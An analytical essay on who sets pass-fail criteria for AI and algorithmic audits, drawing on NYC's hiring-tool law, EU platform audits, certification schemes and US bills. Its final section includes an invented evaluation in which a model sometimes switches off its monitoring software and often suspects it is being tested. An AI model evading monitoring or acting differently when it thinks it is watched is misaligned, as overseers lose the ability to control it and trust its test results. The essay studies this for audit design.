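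Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could move the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

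In the first example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36/200, or 18%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 86/200, or 43%. With the men's rate still at 30%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.43, while the published ratio is 0.8.

Applying this to the published audits, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about ratios that look exact.

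### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers for the study *Null Compliance*. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to look for an audit report and a notice to applicants. The 391 employers were chosen at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

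The search and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. The audit rate may be too high, because the researchers had added to their list some employers they already knew had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, or might have posted its audit somewhere obscure. It might also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot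 tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. In separate interviews, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

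Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, but 53% of the audits in the later collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the students' reports contained about 30 ratios each, and at that number a small share of low ratios can affect many audits. The 53% figure is also some evidence that withholding was far from complete.

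### The city's own checks

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that an employer has used a tool the law covers. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

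In a check of 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

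Vague definitions may explain part of the gap, because two reviewers can honestly disagree about whether the law covers a tool. But the comptroller also criticised how the department took in and handled complaints, which has little to do with definitions. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

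### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The law requires an independent auditor, meaning someone who was not involved in using, developing or distributing the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and found wide disagreement about what this meant in practice. Some employers audited their tools in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough.

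The people interviewed prepared companies for audits, carried out audits, advised on how to fix the problems found, or certified that another auditor had done the job properly. Several did more than one of these. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company audits, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another thought that working closely with clients improved audits because the clients then kept better data. Both views may be right, since an auditor who helps a client organise its records will have more to examine but will also be less inclined to find fault with them.

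Even independent auditors had trouble getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, but outside vendors usually build the tools and hold much of the data. Some vendors resisted handing it over. One client had no data on its applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split because the national population is about half men and half women.

The rules also said little about which data to use. One auditor said of a client's records that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", adding that the firm would never do so, but readers of the published ratio cannot check. The same auditor objected that the formula compares the other groups with whichever did best, which nobody knows until the results are in. Traditional tests for discrimination name the protected group beforehand.

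### A framework modelled on financial auditing

Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks an algorithm against a public list of conditions drawn from a law or other standard. They disclose that they all work for BABL AI, a company that has used the framework for Local Law 144 audits since 2022.

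Each condition has to be specific enough that the auditor can decide from the evidence whether the algorithm meets it. Lam and colleagues cite the characteristics of suitable criteria in ISAE 3000. They also adapt two kinds of engagement from accounting. They call a direct engagement a "direct assessment", and they call an attestation engagement, in which the company does the testing, an "indirect verification". The auditor establishes what the system does, reviews the company's documents, checks that the evidence is genuine, publishes a report and issues a certificate.

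For Local Law 144 they chose indirect verification and wrote 14 main criteria:

- Eight concern the impact ratios. The company must define the tool, the data, the groups and what counts as a favourable result, and must disclose the ratios.
- Three concern governance. Someone at the company must be accountable for the risk of bias, with defined duties, and must have carried them out.
- Three require the company to have assessed the tool's risks, including risks of bias.

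This goes well beyond the law, whose only explicit requirement for the audit is the calculation. The second and third groups came from research on bias and from BABL AI's own experience, so the firm was setting part of the standard as well as applying it. The additions were probably an improvement, since a company that can explain why it counted interviews rather than job offers as the favourable result has at least thought about what it is measuring. But none of the 14 main criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a company could document everything properly, report a ratio of 0.5 and still satisfy them.

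A "pass" on such an audit is therefore weaker evidence of a tool's fairness than many readers would assume. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor (the audits they cite are BABL AI's) declared tools to have "passed" even when sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by that auditor with a "failed" result. Readers can learn little from a verdict that is always the same, though this doesn't show that the firm was lenient, since clients can fix problems before the audit ends or withhold a bad report.

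Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not bring over everything from financial auditing. Companies can shop for a lenient auditor, and little stops auditors from competing on leniency. An audit firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. Algorithm auditors also lack most of the network of regulators, standard-setters and training bodies that financial auditors work within. They have no agreed set of verdicts like the four standard opinions in financial auditing, which readers know how to interpret. Under Local Law 144, a tool doesn't have to pass its audit for the employer to comply.

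### The EU requires a verdict

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. Article 37 requires these platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", the level of a full financial audit.

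Unlike New York, the EU specifies the possible verdicts. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable, according to the Act as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The report goes to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action.

The Commission added a delegated regulation with detailed rules on auditors' independence and qualifications, and on how they should plan, carry out and report their work. Auditors must begin by considering three risks that accountants will recognise: that the platform breaches a duty, that its own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable. But as *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains, neither the Act nor the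 regulation specifies how much evidence is enough. The Commission judges that case by case.

The regulation thus resembles an auditing standard, but auditors had only the wording of the Act in place of an accounting framework. Some of the Act's duties are clear enough to check, but others depend on undefined phrases such as "plain and intelligible language". Earlier research cited by Solarova and colleagues found that platforms and auditors had developed their own interpretations and benchmarks.

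### Three duties, four reports

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the two firms dealt with three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not tell whether the options had worked throughout the period |
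| Show no adverts based on profiling to users the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of Commission proceedings |
| Do not target adverts using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Noted that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on a contract making the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

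The auditors' methods differed on every duty, and EY's differed between two of its clients. For recommendations, checking that a setting changes what users see is a stronger test than checking that the setting exists, because a setting that did nothing would still pass the weaker one.

Whether a platform meets its duty to minors can depend on how "reasonable certainty" is defined. Suppose 1,000 fourteen-year-olds use a platform, and 300 of them gave a false age when they joined. The platform shows profile-based adverts to those 300 but not to the other 700, and its software could identify 200 of the 300 from their behaviour. If "reasonable certainty" means the stated age, the platform complies fully. If it includes what the software could tell, the platform is breaking the rule for 200 children.

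It is unclear whether EY or Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose the definition. Solarova and colleagues attribute it to EY in one passage and describe it as Meta's approach in another. Either way, it came from the company under audit or the firm it had hired. All four reports say that the auditors followed ISAE 3000, which requires suitable criteria. An undefined "reasonable certainty" would hardly qualify, so someone had to define it before the auditor could reach a conclusion.

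KPMG was more open about its limits, saying it lacked the evidence to assess every change TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern holds, a platform gets a more favorable conclusion from an auditor who asks for less evidence.

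More innocent explanations are possible. KPMG may have had worse records to work with, and EY may have described fuller tests in the confidential parts of its reports, which the researchers did not see. The researchers may also judge conventional auditing more harshly because they favour another method, in which auditors create simulated users and observe what the platform shows them. But their concern about relying on what a platform says about itself is reasonable. In earlier research, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

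Later audits in Europe should have a little more guidance, because in 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors. In New York, where the rules stayed the same, repetition alone did not produce better audits. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit each year for a tool still in use. Almost all of the successors used the same auditor and the same type of data, and some appeared to reuse data from the same period.

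### What independence rules could and couldn't do

New York's lawmakers set most of the measure but no threshold (*m* and *t* in the earlier notation for a pass-or-fail rule). The EU's lawmakers required a verdict but often set neither a measure nor a threshold.

Stricter independence rules could have ruled out in-house audits and stopped auditors from advising the companies they audited, which would have fixed some of what went wrong in New York. But the most serious failures happened before or after the audit, when employers decided whether the law covered them and whether to post the result. An independent auditor could not have prevented either failure. Auditors reported ratios below 0.8 in more than half of the published audits, so a fixed formula seems to have produced some unwelcome numbers even when employers or vendors were paying the auditors.

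In the EU, the platforms pay their auditors too, and Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors become dependent on the companies they examine. Their comparison can't show whether this happened, because two honest firms with no agreed benchmark could easily have produced the same differences. A regulator would have to define "reasonable certainty" before judging whether EY had been too lenient with Meta, and publishing that definition would leave the next auditor less room for leniency.

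### How hiring tools and platforms differ from dangerous capabilities

In some ways, evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities have an easier job. Only a few companies, all well known, build the most capable models, so a law on frontier models would leave less doubt about who was covered than Local Law 144 does. Evaluators can also repeat a test on the same version of a model, while a platform's recommender system keeps changing as it learns from its users.

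Most of the other differences make evaluating dangerous capabilities harder than auditing hiring tools. A hiring tool processes thousands of applicants, and an auditor with good records can count how many of each group it selected, but nobody can count catastrophes that way. Auditors of hiring tools want to know what a tool does in ordinary use, whereas evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know the most a model could do for a determined attacker, so their results depend heavily on how hard they try. Their results can also be more dangerous to publish, because a working attack could help a criminal, while an impact ratio may embarrass an employer.

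Auditors in both regimes also had legal backing, at least formally. A platform may choose its auditor but must have one, whereas most evaluators of frontier models work by invitation.

Finally, an impact ratio of 0.7 is meaningful outside Local Law 144. Regulators and lawyers have applied the four-fifths rule under discrimination law for decades, so a rejected applicant can take the figure to someone who knows how to use it. That is also why some employers would rather not publish it. A 30-hour time horizon has no such history, so an evaluator who reports one must also explain why anyone should worry about it.

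## Who else could set the criteria?

Regulators, not auditors, decided what the four-fifths rule means, and someone will have to decide what AI evaluators' scores mean. The candidates are developers, evaluators, an independent standards board, private certifiers and governments.

No legislature, standards board or evaluator has enough knowledge, authority and independence to set the criteria alone, but they could divide the work. A legislature is best placed to decide how much risk the public should accept. A standards board could turn that decision into thresholds and approve the tests that evaluators design.

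| Who writes the criteria | Best argument for it | Main weakness | Threat it removes | Threat it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They know their models best and can revise quickly | They have the largest stake in the verdict | Pressure on evaluators to soften their own thresholds | Self-interest and self-review |
| Evaluators | They know the tests and see several developers' models | They have no mandate to decide how much risk others accept | The developer's self-interest in the criteria | Self-review, and an interest in their own benchmarks |
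| A standards board | It sells nothing to the companies under assessment | It is slow, and powerless without legal backing | Evaluators' self-review | Familiarity, if its members come from the same few organisations |
| Private certifiers | Buyers want certificates, and certifiers can update quickly | They need customers | Dependence on any one developer, if they have many clients | Self-interest in selling certificates |
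| Governments | They have a public mandate and can enforce the result | They lack experts and move slowly | Dependence on developers' invitations | Political pressure on the verdict |

### Developers and evaluators

A developer usually sees a new capability before any outsider does, and it can amend its framework without waiting for a committee. It also controls the protections that a threshold is supposed to trigger, so it can match the two. These are good reasons to ask developers to propose criteria but not to let them decide, since a company that can move its own threshold has an incentive to do so when a valuable model gets close to it.

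Brundage and colleagues prefer to let evaluators, whom they call auditors, define metrics, choose how to draw out a model's abilities and set the criteria for success or failure. They worry that early standardisation would lock in immature methods. They also point out that important problems may appear only during an assessment, and that a company can formally meet a narrow commitment while leaving serious risks unexamined.

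But evaluators who set criteria are vulnerable to pressure from the developers they evaluate. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to independence. An evaluator paid equally by five frontier developers would get more than that, 20%, from each. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a company might sue over an unfavourable result, and that the damages could be far larger than the evaluator's fee. An evaluator that used someone else's threshold could defend itself by showing that it applied the threshold correctly, but one that wrote the threshold would also have to justify it.

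### Boards that write standards and inspect auditors

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that just writing more audit standards for AI would do harm, because it would produce more inconsistent standards that nobody follows. They propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods and standards and update them as AI changes. Their models are aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting. They argue that auditors should examine the whole process of developing an AI system, not just the finished product, and should involve the people the system affects.

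The best feature of this proposal is that a board would be responsible for maintaining the standard. If a committee publishes a standard and disbands, nobody is left to withdraw it when the tests no longer suit newer models. A board would also have basic matters to settle, such as who does what in an audit. Davis and colleagues found that more than half of the 58 documents in their review did not specify a role for the auditor. But a board needs someone to enforce its rules. The American accountants' board passed its tax-credit rule in 1962 but had to give in when the SEC would not enforce it.

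Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with legal powers. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. The AI version would set standards for auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. It could fine them for serious violations or withdraw their accreditation. A government would have final approval of its standards, but as a non-profit it could pay staff more than a government agency can.

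The paper gives two reasons for wanting such a body. Standards that are too rigid turn audits into box-ticking that misses the real risks, while standards that are too flexible let companies shop for a favourable opinion and auditors cut corners. The paper proposes keeping the goals fixed and letting the practices change. To make capture less likely, the board would have several sources of funding and many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove its members.

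### Can auditors choose the criteria under a board?

Brundage and colleagues want a board that sets standards and auditors who set criteria. They also want every audit to apply "predefined criteria" for what counts as sufficient evidence. These criteria could come from regulations, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. They acknowledge that no accepted set of criteria is detailed enough yet.

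These recommendations are fairly compatible when applied to the measure. A board could require auditors to register their plans, show that each test measures what they say it measures, and keep enough records for someone else to repeat the work. An inspector could check all this without dictating the test. A footnote in the paper makes much the same point, pairing auditors' autonomy with standard best practices and openness to oversight bodies.

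They fit less well for the verdict. One inspection method the paper suggests is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In the earlier toy example, an evaluator can choose among five defensible, independent measures, and a model has a 30% chance of passing on each. Suppose the first and second auditors each pick a measure at random. They pick the same one a fifth of the time and then agree. Otherwise, they agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. The overall chance of agreement is

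0.2 + 0.8 × 0.58 ≈ 0.66

so they disagree about a third of the time, even though neither has done anything wrong. An inspector who treated every disagreement as a bad audit would punish a lot of honest auditors, and one who excused every disagreement would never catch a lenient one.

The choice of the PCAOB as a model partly explains the problem. The PCAOB writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms, but a separate body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules. A copy of the PCAOB for AI would therefore supply standards for how to audit, but not the criteria to audit against. People often confuse the two kinds of standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, for example, credits IFRS to the IAASB, which writes auditing standards, instead of the International Accounting Standards Board.

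PCAOB inspectors can count deficient audits because they have standards to judge them against. The Journal of Accountancy reports that inspectors found significantly fewer cases of firms issuing opinions without enough evidence in their 2025 inspections than in 2024. An AI inspectorate could similarly count missing records and unregistered plans, but it could not count how many thresholds were too lenient until somebody had decided what the thresholds should be.

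### Accountants and insurers

Private certifiers have moved faster than any board. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body that wrote America's accounting rules until 1973, announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk these systems pose. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

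The certification combines two sets of criteria. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and privacy. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents.

| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The AICPA, with public consultation | AIUC, with outside partners and a consortium of companies |
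| Who does the assessment | Licensed independent accountants | AIUC tests and certifies; accredited firms gather audit evidence |
| Who approves the assessors | State boards that license accountants | AIUC |
| Who earns money from it | Accounting firms, many of whose staff belong to the AICPA | AIUC, which also sells insurance, and the accredited firms |

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, which accountants use to assess controls over organisations' information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A working group published a draft in late October and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The process is open, but the AICPA is again writing the criteria for work its own members sell.

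AIUC has more roles to keep separate. According to Schellman, one of the firms that gather evidence for the certificate, AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. Schellman's chief executive is Avani Desai, who raised the question of who audits the AI auditors. AIUC also accredits the evidence-gathering firms, runs tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for AI agents.

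For ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, separate bodies write the standard, accredit the certifiers and certify companies. The accounting firm Sensiba, for example, certifies companies against it under accreditation from ANAB. Sensiba also has provisional accreditation for another standard, AIUC-1, but from the company that owns that standard.

AIUC can reasonably reply that an insurer loses money if it certifies bad products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it charges $40,000 for a certificate and $60,000 for a policy that pays up to $5 million. If a shoddy agent has a 3% chance of causing a full claim, the expected payout is $150,000, which is more than the $100,000 the insurer collects. Few other assessors have such a direct reason to be strict.

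If the customer buys the certificate without the policy, though, AIUC keeps its $40,000 whatever happens. Even with a policy, a disaster that costs the public $1 billion would cost the insurer only $5 million. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to write careful criteria for ordinary business losses, but much less reason to worry about the catastrophes that frontier evaluators study.

The consortium is another point in AIUC's favour. KPMG says it has more than 250 members, all security leaders from large American companies. Many of these companies presumably buy AI agents, so they are among the certificate's intended users. Under ISAE 3000, users' involvement in selecting criteria is a good sign. But KPMG is joining after getting a certificate for its own AI system, so at least one member has also been assessed. That is acceptable if members only advise, but less so if a certified company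 can help weaken a requirement it finds awkward.

An accountant asked to rely on AIUC-1 would also have to consider whether it counts as "established". That status normally requires a transparent process, such as SOC 2's public consultation. AIUC-1 may well be suitable, but the accountant should check this rather than presume it.

### European standards and American bills

Unlike boards and certifiers, governments can make a threshold binding on a company that objects to it. They also have the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, but they have found it harder to produce the technical detail.

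The EU's AI Act leaves much of that detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, by April 2025. They missed the deadline and later aimed for the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

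Those standards concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, so even a complete set would not define when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard for those models exists. Under this arrangement, neither the company nor its assessor sets the criteria, at least formally. But much of the expertise on standards committees comes from industry, so developers' interests can still influence the criteria.

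The United States has no comparable law. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much of the standard-setting they would require the government to do.

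| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Who would probably end up setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Developers and evaluators, except when the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator, through its approvals and refusals |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The government, and courts after harm has occurred |

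The last column is an inference from how each scheme would work. An agency that must approve every advanced model needs some rule for refusing one, even if it never publishes the rule. A court that holds a developer liable has to decide how careful the developer should have been, but it does so only after someone has been hurt.

When the FRONTIER Act was still new, Restrepo (2026) suggested in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The Act's revised version has no binding standards, so it would leave the same gap as New York City's law on hiring tools, which made an assessment compulsory without deciding what counts as passing. The regulator's power to block a model would help only if developers could predict when it would use that power.

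Other lawmakers may add to the list. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the role federal testing would play.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

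A waiting period is unusually easy to check, because it only requires counting days. But someone would first have to define both "much stronger" and the "risky" training that could be blocked. If the law left these terms undefined, evaluators would face the same argument they faced over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of two.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator towards rules that suit the industry. Large developers can afford assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than small competitors can, so a rule that raises everyone's costs may leave the largest companies better off.

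Amodei's motives don't determine whether the plan is good, and parts of it would work against Anthropic itself, which could have a training run blocked or lose up to three months. The charge is more serious for criteria. A new regulator with few experts would be tempted to borrow a threshold from a developer's framework, because those are the most detailed available. The law would then look independent but contain one company's view of which risks matter. OpenAI has a threshold for hacking and Anthropic does not, so it would matter whose framework the regulator copied.

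Developers should be able to comment on the criteria, because they know things the regulator needs to know, but someone else should have the final say. Performance auditors follow this rule with the bodies they assess. Publishing the comments would let outsiders see which changes each developer had asked for.

Governments also have their own interests. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may prefer a lenient threshold, and one that dislikes a particular company may prefer a strict one. If several governments shared control of a board, it would be harder for any one of them to set the threshold to suit itself, but the board would also have to satisfy more people before it could change anything.

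### Few experts and short-lived tests

The most serious objection to having another body set the criteria is that the people who understand them already work for developers and evaluators. A standards board that hired ten of METR's 35 or so employees would gain good technical staff but badly damage one of the few organisations able to apply its standards. If it hired nobody from developers or evaluators, it would probably write tests that models could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to what the tests were meant to measure.

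Governments can build some of this expertise, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But such work can quickly become outdated, as the first models AISI tested there showed.

Standard-setters usually work more slowly than models improve. In METR's more recent results, time horizons have doubled roughly every four months. If that pace continued, they would grow by a factor of about 1.6 during the AICPA's 11-week consultation on SOC 2, and by a factor of about 23 in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect. A test that was hard when Congress passed the law could be trivial by then.

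AIUC does better on speed. According to Sensiba, it updates AIUC-1 every quarter in response to new capabilities, research and incidents. Three months corresponds to a factor of only 1.7. But each update also gives the company a chance to make the standard easier for its customers to meet. Consultation is slow partly because it gives people time to notice such changes.

These figures are a stronger argument against writing tests into law than against writing thresholds into law, since a threshold defined by deaths or economic damage doesn't become easier to reach because models improve. Brundage and colleagues are right to want fixed goals and changing practices, but the goals have to be specific enough to constrain the practices, and a goal like "keep catastrophic risk low" would last for decades without ruling anything out.

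### Separating the writers from the testers

Lawmakers could set the acceptable chance of a specified harm and let a board decide which test results would indicate that level of risk. The board would still need evaluators to design the tests. Because the field is so small, it may be more practical to separate roles for each test than to create two permanent professions. For instance, an evaluator who designed a hacking test could be barred from voting on its approval and from running it in an official assessment.

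This would remove the worst of the self-review threat without wasting the designer's knowledge. The designer could still supply the code and advise whoever ran the test, since an inexperienced tester may fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. But two evaluators could still quietly approve each other's tests, so the board would need some voting members who don't work for evaluators or developers, even if they knew less about the subject. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer take narrow technical roles rather than lead an audit, and a board could limit their roles in the same way.

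The board should also set the criteria before anyone tests the model. If the evaluator only has to register a plan in advance, it can still register the most lenient test if it can guess the results. The board could instead approve a pool of tests and draw one at random after the developer has submitted its model. In the earlier example of five tests with different pass rates, a random draw would cut the model's chance of passing from 50% to 30%. Developers would also find it harder to tune a model to a particular test.

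The drawback is that two equally dangerous models could get different verdicts because they happened to be given different tests. Running every test would avoid this, but the board would then have to decide how to combine the results. If a model has an independent 30% chance of passing each of five tests, it has a 16% chance of passing at least three and only a 0.2% chance of passing all five. The choice between those rules affects the outcome far more than most disputes about an individual test, and it depends largely on whether people would rather delay a safe model or release a dangerous one. The board should therefore derive the rule from the lawmakers' decision about risk and publish the rule in advance.

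The board should also revise its tests on a timetable, for example every six months. A developer with a disappointing result could ask for a change, but it would have to wait for the next review, and the old criteria would still decide its case. At each changeover, evaluators could run the old and new tests on the same models to find out which new score corresponds to the old threshold. This would not work once models score close to 100% on the old test, because a perfect score doesn't show how well a model could do on harder questions.

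Some tests will fail between reviews, as Zero Energy did on its first use. The board could plan for that by deciding in advance what a perfect score means. The cautious rule would treat the model as having reached the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. This would give the developer a reason to help build the harder test quickly, but the board would have to make sure that the developer did not also approve it.

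## Can an evaluator report usefully without a pass mark?

Until thresholds are set, evaluators can still write useful reports without a pass or fail verdict. They can list findings, test the developer's own claims, review a structured safety argument, or grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. With any of these reports, someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and readers can't always tell who that is.

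An invented evaluation shows how the reports differ. A developer uses its newest model as a programmer inside the company, and in October the model works through 500,000 sessions while monitoring software records what it does. An evaluator wants to know whether the model tries to get round the monitoring, and spends three weeks on two checks:

- It draws 3,000 sessions at random from logs that the developer supplies, and searches them for commands that stop or alter the monitoring software. It finds one such session. The developer explains that an engineer had asked the model to fix a frozen computer.
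- It runs the model 1,000 times on a test task that the model could finish sooner by switching off the monitor. The model does so four times. In 380 runs, its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.

| Form of report | What the evaluator might write |
|---|---|
| Findings only | "We compared the commands in 3,000 randomly selected sessions with the 12 on the agreed list. One session contained a listed command. The developer told us that an engineer had asked the model to fix a frozen computer." |
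| Claim testing | "The developer claims that the model never tried to subvert its monitoring in October. We could not confirm this. We do not count the session we found as an attempt, but our sample could easily have missed others." |
| Review of a safety argument | "The developer argues that the model rarely evades monitoring at work because it rarely did so in tests. We do not accept this step, because the model often suspected a test." |
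| Graded confidence | "Limited assurance: in three weeks, using logs that the developer supplied, we found no evidence that the model regularly evades monitoring." |

All four are honest accounts of the same results, but a hurried reader would find the last one far more reassuring than the third.

### Findings without a conclusion

Accountants already offer a findings-only service, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner and the client agree on the procedures, and the client acknowledges that they suit the purpose of the engagement. The practitioner then carries them out and reports the results without giving an opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions. The subject need not be financial, and the IAASB's examples include passenger numbers, lottery draws and the destruction of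 counterfeit goods.

A finding has to be a fact that different practitioners would report in the same way if they followed the same procedure. The evaluator in the example therefore needs a list of commands to look for, because two people could read the same log and disagree about whether the model had attempted "subversion". The IAASB is also strict about wording. "Compare" and "recalculate" are usually acceptable, "certify" and "significant" may not be, and even "test" and "evaluate" are too imprecise unless the practitioner specifies the work. AISI would have to drop its statement that its results "support" OpenAI's rating of Astra, because that is a conclusion.

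One of the IAASB's sample reports concerns a company's purchasing. The practitioner identifies 37 contracts worth over $25,000 and finds that one of them, worth $65,000, had not been put out to bid. Management says there was an emergency. For 26 of the contracts, the company paid a different amount from the one agreed, which management attributes to a 1% rise in sales tax. The practitioner reports these explanations as management's and doesn't judge them.

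With this form of report, the client judges which procedures are appropriate, and readers judge what the findings mean. That division is sensible if the client is a regulator, but a developer can choose procedures that avoid areas likely to produce unfavorable findings. The self-interest threat has then moved from the evaluator to the developer. A practitioner must refuse the work if they know that someone chose the procedures to bias readers' decisions, but they may never find out.

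Small details of a procedure can also act as thresholds. In another sample report, the parties agreed to ignore payment differences of up to $100. If they had agreed to ignore differences of up to 2%, the 26 mismatched contracts would have produced no exceptions.

The accountants' ethics code contains no independence requirements for this work, although practitioners must still be objective and must tell readers whether any independence rules applied. The omission makes some sense because a practitioner who only compares and counts makes few choices that bias could influence. The same is true of an evaluator who searches logs for listed commands, but much less so of one who tries to draw out a model's best performance, because that score depends partly on the evaluator's skill.

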